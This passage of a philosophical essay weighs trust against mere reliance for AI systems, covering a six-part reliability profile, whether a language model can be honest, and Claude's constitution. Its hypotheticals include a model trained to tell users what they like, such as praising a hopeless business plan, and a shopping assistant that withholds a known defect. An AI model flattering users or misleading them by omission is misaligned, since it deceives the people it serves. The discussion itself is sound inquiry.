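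A malfunctioning nanny could hurt the child just as badly, however, so the argument must assume either that betrayal is a further harm or that goodwill is more likely to fail than machinery. Betrayal is a further harm, but parents would presumably accept a greater risk of hurt feelings for a lower risk of injury. Goodwill might well lower the risk of injury. A bookshelf doesn't need goodwill because its job never changes, but a nanny will sooner or later face a situation that its designers didn't foresee. Goodwill doesn't guarantee good judgement, as Baier's example of the babysitter who painted the nursery purple shows, but a nanny with neither goodwill nor an instruction that fits the emergency might do nothing at all.

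### A profile with six parts

A team from Bochum and Dortmund, made up of the computer scientists Carina Newen and Emmanuel Müller and the philosopher Albert Newen, would keep the idea of trustworthiness but stop treating it as a yes-or-no matter. TU Dortmund University's *Six Criteria for the Reliability of AI* describes their proposal, which is to rate a system on six dimensions and so give it a profile. It applies to people, institutions and ordinary machines as well as to AI:

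- *Functionality* is how well the system does its core task, and whether anyone guarantees this.
- *Transparency* is how far people can see how it works.
- *Uncertainty* covers the quality of its data and models and their security against misuse.
- *Embodiment* is how far it is physical or virtual.
- *Immediacy* is how far the user is communicating with it.
- *Commitment* is how far it can have an obligation to the user.

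A profile has advantages over a single verdict. Volkswagen's cars would have scored well for functionality in the laboratory and badly for transparency, which might have prompted someone to test them on the road. A pocket calculator and a chatbot might both do their core tasks well, but the chatbot also talks to its users as if it had an obligation to them. Albert Newen thinks it is dangerous to trust a chatbot in a personal way, because it has no such obligation.

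The six dimensions don't all seem to be parts of the same thing, though. Functionality and commitment affect whether a system deserves trust, while embodiment and immediacy seem to affect mostly whether people will trust it, since being chatty or having a body doesn't make a chatbot more accurate. Simion and Kelp's complaint about lists also applies, and it is hard to weigh a high rating on one dimension against a low rating on another. TU Dortmund University uses "reliability" and "trustworthiness" more or less interchangeably for the whole profile. Ryan would object to this, and might point out that commitment is the only one of the six ratings an engineer wouldn't recognise.

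### Can a model be honest?

The low rating for commitment assumes that a language model has nothing like a motive to honor its users' trust. Some developers are trying to give their models one. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a long statement of values called a constitution. The Prindle Institute's *Three Moral Puzzles in Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic's hope that Claude will be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". The constitution also treats honesty as central to Claude's character.

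Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) show in *Honesty and Its Limits* that honesty involves more than saying true things. They use an example from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues consider an act honest towards someone to the extent that it gives them good reason to trust the agent to cooperate with them in whatever they are doing together. Mary's answer gives John good reason not to trust her in this way.

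They conclude that a system can be called "honest" only if it makes sense to treat it as a person, because honesty depends on trust and not on mere reliance. If it doesn't make sense to treat a language model as a person, people can ask whether its statements are true and complete, but not whether it is honest. On this view, when Anthropic aims to make Claude honest, it either assumes that Claude can sensibly be treated as a person, which many philosophers deny, or uses the word loosely.

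It may be easier to investigate whether a model has anything like a motive than whether it is a person. In a thin sense, a motive is a lasting disposition that explains behaviour across many situations, including new ones. Suppose two models have given equally accurate answers in every test so far. Training has made one favour answers that people like, and its raters happened to like true ones. The other favours true answers whether or not people like them. Their answers will differ as soon as a user would prefer to hear something false, such as that a hopeless business plan is brilliant. Testers can set up such situations without settling whether either model feels anything.

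Lackey's creationist teacher gives accurate lessons because her school wants her to teach evolution. If a new head teacher told her to teach creationism, she would do that too, while a colleague who believed in evolution might object. Her pupils are therefore relying on the school's policy. Likewise, a model whose accuracy depends on its instructions is only as dependable as whoever writes them, and users seldom see those instructions. A model that stayed accurate under pressure from its operator would be more dependable than one that didn't, even if neither had any beliefs.

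A defender of the sufficiency claim can accept all of this and reply, as with the autonomous weapon, that such motives matter because they make behaviour reliable over a wider range of conditions. That seems right for false statements, but the reply works less well for Mary's kind of answer. Suppose two shopping assistants run on language models and never say anything false about a product. When a customer asks whether a washing machine is quiet, both say that it is. One adds that machines of this model often leak after a year, while the other has the same information and leaves it out. If the required function is to answer questions truthfully, the two are equally reliable, but only the first deserves the customer's trust.

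The defender will want to widen the assistant's function to include telling customers what they need to know. This is less evasive than it was with the television, because the wider standard existed before anyone built a shopping assistant. The philosopher Paul Grice argued decades ago that people in conversation expect each other to be as informative as the exchange requires. But how much it requires depends on the speaker's role. Many people would expect a salesman to keep quiet about the leaks, but a friend who did so would be letting the customer down.

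Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think this is a general problem with training AI to be honest, because nobody has settled what role these systems have. They describe an accountant who has promised a dishonest boss to lie to the auditors. Lying would keep the promise to the boss but betray the auditors' trust. A shopping assistant that stays silent about the leaks may likewise be doing exactly what it was set up to do for the shop. Somebody has to decide whether it works for the shop or for the customer before anyone can train it to be honest or test whether it is.
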